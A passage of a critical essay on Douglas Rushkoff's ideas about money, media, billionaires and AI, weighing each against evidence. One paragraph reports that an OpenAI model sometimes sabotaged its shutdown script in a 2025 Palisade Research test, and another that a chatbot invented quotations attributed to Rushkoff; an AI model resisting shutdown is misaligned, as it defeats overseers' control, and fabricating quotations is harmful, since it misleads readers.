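
or about 163 units after ten years and more than 200 after fifteen. A bakery that bakes the same number of loaves every year can't support this. Either output grows, or prices rise, or somebody goes bankrupt. Rushkoff gave Nelson a steeper version, in which a business borrows $100,000 and must find $200,000 or $300,000 ten years later, which it can only get from other people who have borrowed.

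The sums are correct, but they leave out that the same unit of money can make several payments in a year. Suppose the baker pays the 5 units of interest first, and the bank's owner spends them on bread. The baker now has 100 units again and repays the loan. He has paid 105 units with only 100 in existence, and his bakery is the same size as before. He could also keep the loan for as long as he and the owner like, paying 5 units of interest and selling the owner 5 units' worth of bread each year.

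*The role of interest in the unsustainability of growth* (2023) proves the point more generally, using a model with little except a debtor, a creditor and a financial sector that charges for its services. If the creditor spends her interest, the loan and total income both stay constant. If she lends it back to the debtor, he spends it, so total income still stays constant, but the loan grows exponentially. The paper counts both cases as compatible with zero growth. The second is consistent with the equations, but it is hard to imagine a bank allowing it. Ignoring charges, the baker's 100 units would grow to almost 1,150 after fifty years at 5 percent, and no sensible lender would keep extending credit to a man whose income had not changed.

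The dispute is therefore about what lenders do with the interest they receive, which Rushkoff partly recognized in 2009. Jon Lebkowsky, who led the readers' discussion, asked him whether the claim about missing money was completely correct. Rushkoff answered that the problem shrinks if money circulates fast enough, but that money which touches a bank is "grounded" until the bank lends it again. His answer is too strong, since banks also pay wages, rent and dividends. The economist Mathias Binswanger made a better version of the argument. He argued that banks must keep part of their profits as a cushion against bad loans, and that this part doesn't return to their borrowers. He concluded that zero growth was impossible in the long run.

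Jackson and Victor (2015) tested this in *Credit creation and the 'growth imperative'*. Their model of a national economy tracks every payment between households, firms, banks and government, and it requires banks to hold safe assets worth 8 percent of their loans and reserves worth 5 percent of their deposits. Even with these requirements, the economy could stop growing without collapsing. This makes sense, because a bank whose loans have stopped growing doesn't need to keep adding to its safe assets and reserves. Jackson and Victor think the usual argument about interest is wrong, but they take seriously another reason capitalism might depend on growth. If firms need fewer workers each year to make the same goods, only growth keeps everybody employed.

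A stationary economy might also be unpleasant in ways that a general model hides. Terry-Doyle and Barrett (2025), in *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model*, simulated individual households, firms and banks, with productivity either rising by 2 percent a year or staying constant. The economy without growth survived, with lower unemployment and a larger share of income going to workers. It also had more inflation, more concentrated markets and more frequent and severe economic crises. The model left out government, which could soften those crises. Rushkoff's claim is therefore arithmetically wrong, though other respected thinkers have made it too and it raises a legitimate question.

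### The medieval evidence

Rushkoff uses the late Middle Ages to show that money could work differently. In his account, farmers took grain to a store and received a receipt for its weight, which they could break into smaller pieces and spend. The receipts slowly lost value because rats ate some of the grain and the store charged for keeping the rest, so people spent them quickly. Towns grew rich, workers had a four-day or even a three-day week, and people put the surplus into cathedrals such as Chartres. Kings, who were losing ground to the prosperous townsmen, then made local money illegal.

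Medieval Europe did have money that lost value, but it worked differently. Svensson and Westermark (2020), in *Seigniorage through periodic recoinage*, describe a system used at various times in England, Germany, Scandinavia and much of central and eastern Europe. Every so often the authority that ran the mint declared the old coins invalid, and people had to exchange them, commonly at four old coins for three new ones. The authority kept the difference as a tax, which took a quarter of the coins handed in each year where the exchange was annual. Some versions were milder: by the calculation of Moneyness (2024), a blog on monetary history, the English tax came to about 8 percent a year, while the Teutonic Order in Prussia took one coin in seven every ten years.

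The system ended in most places between about 1290 and 1320, so Rushkoff's date of 1300 for the change is a good one, but he gives the wrong cause. Svensson and Westermark find that periodic recoinage worked best in undeveloped economies with few coins. Growing trade between specialised towns ended the system, because there were too many coins to remint and too many places to police, and merchants increasingly used coins that were valid across regions. People also hoarded the money even though it lost value, and the hoards they buried are part of the evidence for how they used it. The system is a poor explanation of the cathedrals, too, because England had given it up by 1125, almost a century before work began on Salisbury Cathedral, and Chartres lies outside the regions where Svensson and Westermark found it.

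They studied coins, so they don't show that grain receipts never existed. In *Hack Money, Hack Banking*, Rushkoff (2009) refers doubters to the historians Fernand Braudel and Carlo Cipolla and to Bernard Lietaer, an economist who campaigned for local currencies. The foil receipts he describes sound like a mixture of the grain-store credits of ancient Egypt, a standard example in writing on currency reform, and the leaf-thin silver pennies of medieval Germany.

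The same article says that the Black Death began after centralised currency had impoverished Europe. Rushkoff told Nelson that the plague came forty years after the currency, but earlier in the interview he dated the currency's invention to the late 1300s, which is after the plague reached Europe in 1347.

Local money may still be useful today, whatever happened in 1300, and Rushkoff's proposals for it are usually modest. He would keep the dollar and let communities issue their own currencies alongside it. His best example is Comfort, a restaurant near his home in Hastings-on-Hudson, whose owner wanted to expand but couldn't get a bank loan. The owner instead sold his neighbours "Comfort Dollars", with $100 in cash buying $120 worth of meals. This does avoid bank credit, as Rushkoff says, but it is also a loan at 20 percent interest. It illustrates the economists' reply, since the chef can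 repay more than he received because he repays in cooking, just as the baker repays in bread.

### Program or Be Programmed and Present Shock

Between the book on corporations and the dissertation, Rushkoff looked for biases in software. Each of the ten chapters of *Program or Be Programmed* (2010) describes a tendency of digital media and gives a command for resisting it. The first command is not to be always on. On dial-up bulletin boards, people read a message, thought about it and answered when they were ready, and Rushkoff remembers them as sounding smarter online than in person. People lose that advantage when their phones buzz with every message, but they can regain it by turning the buzzing off.

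Another command is that you may always choose none of the above. A computer stores everything as separate values, so somebody must decide which values to offer, and users seldom ask who. Rushkoff gave Nelson the example of his school library, where he had to read twenty spines to find the book he wanted and sometimes found a better idea on the way. A search engine takes him straight to the title he typed. He is mistaken in thinking that digital sound has a similar defect because of the gaps between samples. A recording that takes more than twice as many samples per second as the highest frequency in the sound contains enough information to rebuild the wave between them, and a compact disc takes 44,100 per second. His argument about who decides the choices doesn't depend on this comparison and is better without it.

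The last command gives the book its title. Rushkoff argues that most people have always been one step behind each new medium. The alphabet produced crowds who listened while a priest read aloud, and printing produced readers when it might have produced writers. Computers now let everyone write, but a small group writes the programs. Bloggers, for example, may not notice that the daily format favours short thoughts. Rushkoff makes a persuasive case for noticing such biases. Learning to program is a weaker remedy, because a user who can read code still can't change Facebook's, and the programmers who can change it work for its owners. Readers need the economic argument of *Life Inc.* to understand those owners' motives.

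*Present Shock* (2013) is about time, and its title is a response to *Future Shock*, Alvin Toffler's 1970 book about people who could not keep up with change. Rushkoff thinks the future has arrived and people have stopped looking ahead. They try to follow everything as it happens and lose track of anything that takes longer. He describes five symptoms. Stories no longer lead anywhere. People try to be in several places at once through their devices. They squeeze long processes into short ones, as when traders buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. They see patterns everywhere because they have no time to trace causes. Some long for an apocalypse because it would bring an ending.

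Rushkoff's account of the first symptom marks a change of mind from the 1990s, when he celebrated the remote control as an escape from other people's stories. He still thinks viewers were right to escape, but he now sees that a story also gives people a reason to put up with the present for the sake of something later. His overall thesis is difficult to test because almost any modern habit can count as a symptom. In 2014 he extended it to medicine, arguing that doctors prefer dramatic cures to slow prevention. This argument has some merit, but he included homeopathy among the gentle methods doctors neglect, and researchers have repeatedly found that it works no better than a placebo.

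### Throwing Rocks at the Google Bus

*Throwing Rocks at the Google Bus* (2016) connects Rushkoff's ideas about software and money. The title refers to protests in the San Francisco area against the private buses that carried Google's employees to work while rents rose around the stops. Rushkoff argues that the protesters had the wrong target, because the passengers were also caught in a system that demands growth, which the subtitle calls "the enemy of prosperity".

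Rushkoff argues that venture capital pushes young companies to keep growing. Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail, so they need the survivors to become enormous. A business that could support its staff and please its customers at a modest size is no use to them. It must therefore expand, usually by driving out competitors or taking a larger cut from the people who do the work, and once it sells shares to the public, the shareholders expect more of the same. Rushkoff's favourite example was Twitter, which investors treated as a disappointment even though it was taking in about $2 billion a year from very short messages. The example is slightly awkward because Twitter was also losing about half a billion dollars a year, but the pressure he describes was real.

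This argument is stronger than the one about interest because it concerns companies, which have identifiable investors with contracts who want them to grow. It doesn't follow that the whole economy must grow, since one company can expand while another shrinks. Rushkoff still connects the two through the Middle Ages. Demassed (2016), a blog report on one of his talks about the book, describes a bazaar where people traded with "market money" that was good for a day, until monarchs replaced it with their own currency. This version omits the grain store but has the same moral.

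His remedies mostly concern ownership. Drivers or sellers could cooperatively own the platform they work through and keep its profits. A company could write social purposes into its charter so that shareholders can't insist on growth alone, and investors could take regular dividends instead of waiting for a sale. He also recommends shorter working weeks and, again, local currencies. He calls the general idea digital distributism, after an early twentieth-century movement in which Catholic writers such as G.K. Chesterton wanted to spread the ownership of land and tools as widely as possible. A summary line in *Articles* describes the practical aim as "circulating value throughout your marketplace". None of these proposals depends on his account of interest or of medieval money. Cooperatives are hard to start because they must compete with rivals that can lose investors' money for years to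 win customers.

### Queens College

While he was writing that book, Rushkoff joined Queens College. In an announcement quoted in Adweek's *Digital Media Guru Douglas Rushkoff Joins CUNY Faculty*, the college called the post his "first full-time academic role" and said that from August 2014 he would help develop a new master's degree in media studies. Until then he had taught part-time, at New York University and later at the New School.

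Rushkoff had expected to end up at a private college. He told the student newspaper, The Knight News, in *Media theorist has big plans for Queens College* that after learning more about student debt and inequality, he realised he could teach a wider range of people at a public college "without feeling guilty". People could also pay for one of his courses without enrolling for a degree. He began with a course on propaganda, which compared Roman games, the Nuremberg rallies and American football matches as uses of spectacle, and a graduate course on media theory, which followed the change from spectators to players.

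Rushkoff's newsletter *I'm still here* (2014) invited activists, charity workers, artists and journalists to apply for the master's programme. Students begin with research methods and media archaeology, the study of old and abandoned media, and finish with a thesis that may be a practical project. Rushkoff also founded the Laboratory for Digital Humanism at the college.

The announcement described Rushkoff as one of the most influential thinkers of the digital age. *Coolhunting for the World's Thought Leaders* (Frick, Guertler and Gloor, 2013) ranked him among the world's ten most influential intellectuals. Many biographies, including Club of Rome's *Rushkoff, Douglas* and one of his Queens College profiles, wrongly attribute this ranking to MIT. Karin Frick and Detlef Guertler worked at the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute, a Swiss think tank that had first published the results in its own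 magazine, and Peter Gloor listed an MIT address. The mistake probably arose because MIT Technology Review listed the top ten in a report, *World's Most Influential Thinkers Revealed* (2013).

The method measured how well blogs connected a thinker to other thinkers. Three researchers chose more than a hundred names by hand. Software then found the most important blogs that mentioned each person, looked for other blogs that linked to them, and built a network in which two thinkers were connected if they appeared on the same page. A person scored highly by lying on many of the shortest paths between others. Rushkoff came sixth of 76, one place below the psychologist Steven Pinker. The searches ran in August and September 2012, and the top blogs were all in English. Frick and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on timing. Thilo Sarrazin, a German politician, came second just after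 publishing a book against the euro, and would have ranked near the bottom by academic citations. The ranking is decent evidence that bloggers were discussing Rushkoff alongside many other well-known people in the summer of 2012, but it can't show that he was more influential than anyone the researchers left off their list.

Queens College's *Faculty* page now omits the line about MIT and lists him as director of the master's programme, a job he took on in autumn 2023. That term the college also opened a track in media arts and performance with its department of drama, theatre and dance. Rushkoff (2023), in *Wanna Make Something Together?*, advertised it to performers who would rather work with a neglected community than appear at Lincoln Center, at about $10,000 a year against $40,000 or more elsewhere. The track took him back to the theatre after forty years. He had also just spent a week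 marking undergraduate papers and thought ChatGPT had written almost half of them, so he wanted to run a course on which nobody would think of handing the work to a machine, except as a joke.

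## Team Human, technology billionaires and artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2026

Rushkoff started his podcast, *Team Human*, in 2016 and had released about 420 episodes by the middle of 2026. He usually opens with a monologue and then talks to a guest, such as an organiser, a scholar, an artist or a magician. Advertisements and listeners' subscriptions fund the podcast. In April 2026 he announced that he was moving his newsletter to the membership site Patreon, where one subscription would also cover ad-free episodes, online discussions with him and admission to live events.

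The name "Team Human" comes from an argument about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Rushkoff often tells audiences about a panel on which a famous transhumanist said that computers would soon overtake people, and that people should then hand over to them and fade away. Rushkoff objected that people are special because they can live with paradox and ambiguity. The transhumanist replied that Rushkoff was only saying so because he was human. Rushkoff accepted this and said he was on Team Human.

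In *The Internet Felt Like This in 1994*, Rushkoff (2026) names the inventor Ray Kurzweil among those who wanted to pass "the evolutionary torch" to robots. This is a little unfair to Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with their machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec came closer to wanting robots to succeed humans. But Rushkoff dislikes merging too. In his June 2026 essay *Just Die*, he compares uploading a mind to saving the latest version of a Word document. He thinks a person is alive through changing and being changed by others, so even a perfect copy would not preserve what makes the person alive.

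*Team Human* (2019) sets out Rushkoff's position in a hundred short numbered sections. He argues that people evolved by cooperating, and that media, money and schools began as ways to connect people but ended up isolating them. Nearly all the opponents in the book are people who own the machines or profit from them, although the slogan suggests a contest between people and machines.

### Survival of the Richest

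In *Survival of the Richest*, Rushkoff (2018) describes meeting some of these opponents. In 2017 he was offered about half his annual professor's salary to speak about the future of technology at a private resort. He expected about a hundred investment bankers, but five very rich men from the hedge fund world came into what he had taken for the green room and sat down at his table.

They began by asking whether to buy bitcoin or Ethereum, and whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change. Then the head of a brokerage firm, who had nearly finished building a bunker, asked, "How do I maintain authority over my security force after the event?" The event was whatever might bring society down, such as a virus, a nuclear explosion or mass unrest. The men spent the rest of the hour discussing how to pay the guards once money was worthless, and how to stop them from choosing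 their own leader. They considered combination locks on the food supply that only they could open, disciplinary collars, and robots. Rushkoff advised them to treat their guards very well now, like members of the family, which amused them.

Rushkoff doesn't name the men, and he is the only source for the meeting. His description of them has also shifted. In the essay, he first calls them hedge fund men, then "the billionaires" a few paragraphs later. In the book that followed, he describes at least two of the five as billionaires. In *Why Billionaires Are Obsessed With the Apocalypse*, a review for The Nation, Pollen (2024) retells the scene without questioning it and describes them all as billionaires with heavy investments in technology.

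Other evidence makes the story believable, though it doesn't confirm what the five men said. In January 2017 the New Yorker published Evan Osnos's interviews with rich Americans, some of them from Silicon Valley, who were preparing for a collapse. Pollen adds evidence of a market for such plans. A Czech entrepreneur has been turning a military compound near Prague into a 323,000-square-foot refuge with a wine cellar, swimming pools and artificial daylight.

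Rushkoff's 2022 book, *Survival of the Richest: Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires*, explains how some technology billionaires think. They believe that enough money and technology will let them escape the harm they cause, a belief Rushkoff calls the Mindset. He calls the calculation behind it the Insulation Equation. A man makes a fortune in a way that damages the world around him, becomes afraid of the damage, and makes more money the same way to protect himself.

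Rushkoff traces the Mindset to the Enlightenment and the scientific revolution, when, he says, Europeans learned to treat nature as something to master. In his description, the Mindset includes a faith that technology can solve any problem, a habit of seeing human relationships as markets, and a wish to rise a level above everyone else, as an investor does by owning the platform on which others compete. Pollen accepts the diagnosis and compares it with Neil Postman's "technopoly", a society in which technology dominates all of culture.

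The Insulation Equation neatly describes a real temptation. The Mindset is a much looser idea. Rushkoff finds it in bunkers, rockets to Mars, virtual reality and research on ageing, but people can want to visit Mars or live longer without wanting to escape from anyone. His opening evidence is also about hedge fund managers who fear their guards, and their fears tell us little about what the founders of technology companies believe.

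J.C. Cole, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Latvia, hardly fits the pattern of the people Rushkoff visited. He was building farms meant to survive a collapse. He told Rushkoff he worried less about gangs with guns than about a woman at the end of his driveway, holding a baby and asking for food.

In *The Joy of Becoming Worthless…except to each other*, Rushkoff (2025) goes further than he did in the book. He says that the very rich are crashing the economy on purpose so that they can control what is left, and that tariffs serve to bankrupt businesses. He infers this intention from the result, but tariffs can ruin a business even if nobody wanted them to.

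Rushkoff had by then come to share the five men's expectation of collapse. In *Embracing Apocalypse*, published on 1 September 2026, he wrote that he had accepted about five years earlier that it was inevitable. He described sitting through the night with a dying relative, angry that he was missing a conference on how to avert the apocalypse. He decided that keeping her company was more useful. He would prepare for collapse by meeting the neighbours and checking on the elderly after a storm.

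### First statements on AI

At first, Rushkoff was interested in how the chatbots that followed ChatGPT affected people. In *How We Taught Technology to Program Humans*, Rushkoff (2023) worried less about whether chatbots were conscious than about how readily users believed they were, since a program that can convince people it has feelings can probably convince them of other things.

In May 2023 more than 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rushkoff wrote the same day that the companies were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'", like a man who wants to look dangerous without having to fight. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, he called the warning a bluff that hid the technology's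 existing harms. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, thought it would be equally reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

It's fair to suspect an executive of bluffing when he keeps building what he warns against, but bluffing doesn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just left Google to talk freely about the danger. Researchers like him fear losing control of AI for a specific reason. Developers train a system by rewarding it for results, but nobody can specify everything they want, so the system may learn to pursue something slightly different. Being switched off would stop it from achieving any goal, so a capable enough system could have reason to prevent a shutdown. When Palisade Research tested this in 2025, an OpenAI model sometimes sabotaged the script meant to shut it down.

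The warnings also did not always suit the industry. In *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025), Fortune reported an open letter from scientists, politicians, celebrities and religious leaders who wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. Asking the government for a ban would be an unusual way to market the technology.

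Rushkoff's interest in AI varied. When he appeared on the technology podcast Machines Like Us in July 2024, he seemed to prefer talking about the television series *Dexter*. According to the summary of the episode, *Douglas Rushkoff Doesn't Want to Talk About AI*, he saw generative AI, which produces text and pictures, as the latest in a long line of communication technologies.

The same year, he reissued *Program or Be Programmed* with an eleventh command and a new subtitle about the AI future. Gizmodo's *Douglas Rushkoff Knows He Fucked Up* records his regret at helping to lead people online in the 1990s, when he was one of those saying, "Come on in, the water's fine." He had made a similar confession in *Coercion* twenty-five years before, but this time he was warning people about AI.

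### The average and the dumbwaiter

Rushkoff (2025), in *AI Could Move Society Toward Its Standardization to the Mean*, argues that a system that produces the most probable answer will pull whatever it is used for towards the average. A language model does assign a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, then picks one and repeats the process. But the probabilities depend on the preceding text, so if a user asks for a sonnet in the style of John Donne, a probable continuation is quite unlike average English. Models also usually pick among several likely words instead of always taking the most likely one, and developers train them further on the answers that people prefer.

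Rushkoff's conclusion is better than his reasoning. In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the resulting stories more highly than those of people who had worked alone, but the stories were also more alike. Rushkoff then extends the argument to politics, claiming that governments are returning to feudalism and authoritarian rule because these have been the most common forms in Western history. No mechanism connects a chatbot's choice of words with a country's form of government, and the drift towards authoritarian government began before chatbots.

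In 2025 Rushkoff also compared AI to the dumbwaiter, a small lift between a kitchen and a dining room. In *Is AI the next Dumbwaiter?* (Rushkoff, 2025), he says that Thomas Jefferson installed one at Monticello so that dinner guests wouldn't have to see the enslaved people who served them. (Jefferson's dumbwaiters actually carried wine, and the food came through a revolving door with shelves, which also hid the servants.) Rushkoff argues that AI looks automatic in the same way, because users never see the women in the Philippines who label its data or the children in Congo who mine cobalt for its hardware.

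The hidden work is real, and Rushkoff's dumbwaiter comparison is a good way to draw attention to it. But he also says that AI shifts labour down the supply chain more than it replaces it, and he supports this with guesses, such as six children in the mines for every actuary who loses a job. A dumbwaiter needs someone at the bottom for every dish, whereas a trained model can answer millions of questions without anyone labelling each answer, so there is no reason to expect the hidden jobs to match the lost ones in number.

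Later in the same essay he assumes that AI really might put people out of work. When a CNN interviewer asked him about the unemployment problem, he replied, "what about the unemployment solution?" He said that he wanted money, things and a meaningful part in society, but not particularly a job. On this view, unemployment is a problem only because people need a job to justify receiving a share of what society produces. This is a reasonable challenge, but someone would still have to arrange for people to receive that share. In 2026 he mentioned a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but did not explain how to win one from the companies whose power he describes.

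Rushkoff still hoped the disruption would lead to something better. According to the summary of his interview *AI as Dumb Waiter 2.0*, he saw the AI revolution as a "last chance" to rewrite society. In the essay, he wrote that AI was exposing existing faults in institutions. If students cheat with a chatbot to get a good mark, for example, their college had already taught them to care mainly about marks.

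### The website and the electricity

In March 2026 a coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which states that AI "should serve humanity, not the reverse". This is almost a definition of Team Human. Rushkoff signed the Technorealism statement in 1998, but he is not among the prominent endorsers listed first on the declaration. They range from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist.

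By his own account, Rushkoff installed Claude, Anthropic's AI system, on his computer that April and had it rebuild his website. It sorted a few thousand articles, interviews and recordings in various formats and made the articles searchable. The job took about five hours, rather than the month he would have expected.

He had read so much about AI's energy consumption that he feared he had used as much as a return flight to Istanbul. The bill came to just under $5. He reasoned that even if Anthropic was selling below cost and used four times as much energy as he had paid for, that would still be only $20 worth.

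At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, $5 buys 50 kilowatt-hours and $20 buys 200, which is about what an American household uses in a week. One passenger's share of the fuel for a return flight from New York to Istanbul contains several thousand kilowatt-hours of energy, so he was right about the flight, even on his pessimistic assumption. He probably overestimated the electricity, because the price of an AI service also has to cover chips, buildings and staff. A bill is therefore only a rough guide to energy use, and it can be even less reliable when a company is losing money to win customers.

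The estimate also leaves out training. If training a model took 50 million kilowatt-hours and 100 million people used it, an equal share would be half a kilowatt-hour each. A heavy user's share should be larger, and companies keep training new models, but the website would still use less energy than a flight. His figure doesn't cover water, mining or chip manufacture, although he had asked about water himself. It also isn't enough to decide whether the world should build so many data centres, because many small uses can add up to a large total.

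The experiment made him briefly hopeful. At a gathering he helped organise in the back room of a vegan restaurant, activists used AI to study why most communes fail and to build a bulletin board where neighbours could offer and request things. It reminded him of the internet in 1994. He wondered whether he was seeing a second chance or another mirage, and asked his readers which it was.

In the same essay, Rushkoff wrote that he was less afraid of a rogue AI than of a "rogue president" or a dozen rogue billionaires using AI. His chief example was Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, who had told investors that constant recording would keep citizens on their best behaviour. This danger is plausible and needs no advance in the technology, but it doesn't make a rogue AI any less likely. The two fears also call for different remedies. An AI that reliably obeyed its owner would ease the worry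 about losing control, but it would make a rogue president more dangerous.

By June, Rushkoff had a rule for his own use of AI. In *Grifters Gonna Grift*, he allowed it for organising files, writing routine reports and even analysing data, but not for writing a novel or a love letter, or for any judgement that somebody is paying a person to make. An acquaintance who had interviewed him for a book about truth in the age of AI sent him proofs full of quotations he had never spoken. Rushkoff worked out that a chatbot had written them. He was angry, but he wrote new quotations to fit the argument the chatbot had given him, and later felt he should have trusted his first instinct and stayed away.

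In *Douglas Rushkoff Interview*, Rushkoff told Jon that his main fear was that people would let AI do the thinking that makes them smarter. When he had AI search 200 of his columns for book material, it confused his own line of thought so much that he needed days to recover. It also saved him four or five hours of paperwork for a foundation. He recommends using AI after doing the main thinking, and favours small, specialised models over a single model meant to do everything.

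### Effective altruism and longtermism

In the summer of 2026 Rushkoff received an invitation to debate William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. He declined because of the time and travel, but preparing for the debate in his head led him to write *Summer of Ludd and the New Presentist Activism*, published on 30 July. It mainly criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

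Rushkoff argues that longtermism has no limiting principle. If future people count and there may be trillions of them, almost any harm to people alive now can seem justified. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion people has an expected value of a million lives, more than most good deeds today could save. Rushkoff treats the person in front of you as "the unit of account" and sides with Albert Camus, who broke with Jean-Paul Sartre in 1952 over whether a better future could justify sacrificing the living.

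MacAskill had answered this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that calculations that justify a harmful act by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would have the best consequences. Longtermists add that much of what they recommend, such as preventing pandemics and nuclear war, protects people who are already alive. So they do have a limiting principle, and the disagreement is about how firm it is. If rights count heavily but not absolutely, a large enough future can still outweigh them. Rushkoff could have cited a 2019 draft in which MacAskill and Hilary Greaves wrote, in a sentence they later removed, that a first evaluation of an action could often ignore its effects over the next hundred or even thousand years.

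Much of the rest is careless. Rushkoff says that effective altruists have never encountered Derek Parfit, whom he presents as a critic of their reasoning. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is one of the movement's main sources, and it argues that human extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed 99 percent of people, because of all the future lives it would prevent. Rushkoff also calls longtermism "the philosophical engine of AI acceleration", although longtermists were among the first to warn against building advanced AI quickly. He would have had a stronger argument if he had pointed out that people who feared the technology helped to fund it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in fraud, invested about $500 million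 in Anthropic.

Rushkoff's alternative is to act well in the present and trust that good conduct on a small scale will produce a good society. He offers this only as a "what if", and it is doubtful, because a town can treat its residents kindly and still bury waste that poisons their grandchildren. He doesn't always reason this way. Three weeks earlier, he cited a *Lancet* forecast of more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 when he attacked the closure of America's foreign aid agency. Effective altruists have long used the same kind of calculation, about distant strangers and future consequences, to argue for malaria nets.

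### Tokens

In *Money is a Forever Chemical, AI is Forever Slop*, published on 22 September 2026, Rushkoff connected AI to his old theory of money. He argues that people have been turning the living world into lasting tokens ever since kings imposed money that lasts. Cryptocurrency did this by burning energy to make digital coins. When it crashed, he says, the makers of chips and data centres needed another excuse, and AI became the new space race "even without a demonstrated function". He points out that AI companies also measure their business in tokens.

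They do, but a token in a language model is a piece of text, often part of a word, and shares only its name with a coin. The history doesn't fit well either. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that Nvidia doesn't make, and AI researchers had been buying Nvidia's processors for a decade before ChatGPT appeared.

As for function, two AI developers had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a system that predicts protein shapes, and by the autumn of 2026 programmers were giving AI whole days of work and mathematicians were using it to prove theorems. Rushkoff also had his own evidence that AI worked, because in April Claude had built the searchable archive where he published the essay.

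Rushkoff's argument about the investment is stronger. Chinese companies were giving capable models away, and he doubted that American firms could recover their enormous investments by selling something that customers could get free. That would be a serious problem for the investors, however useful the models were.
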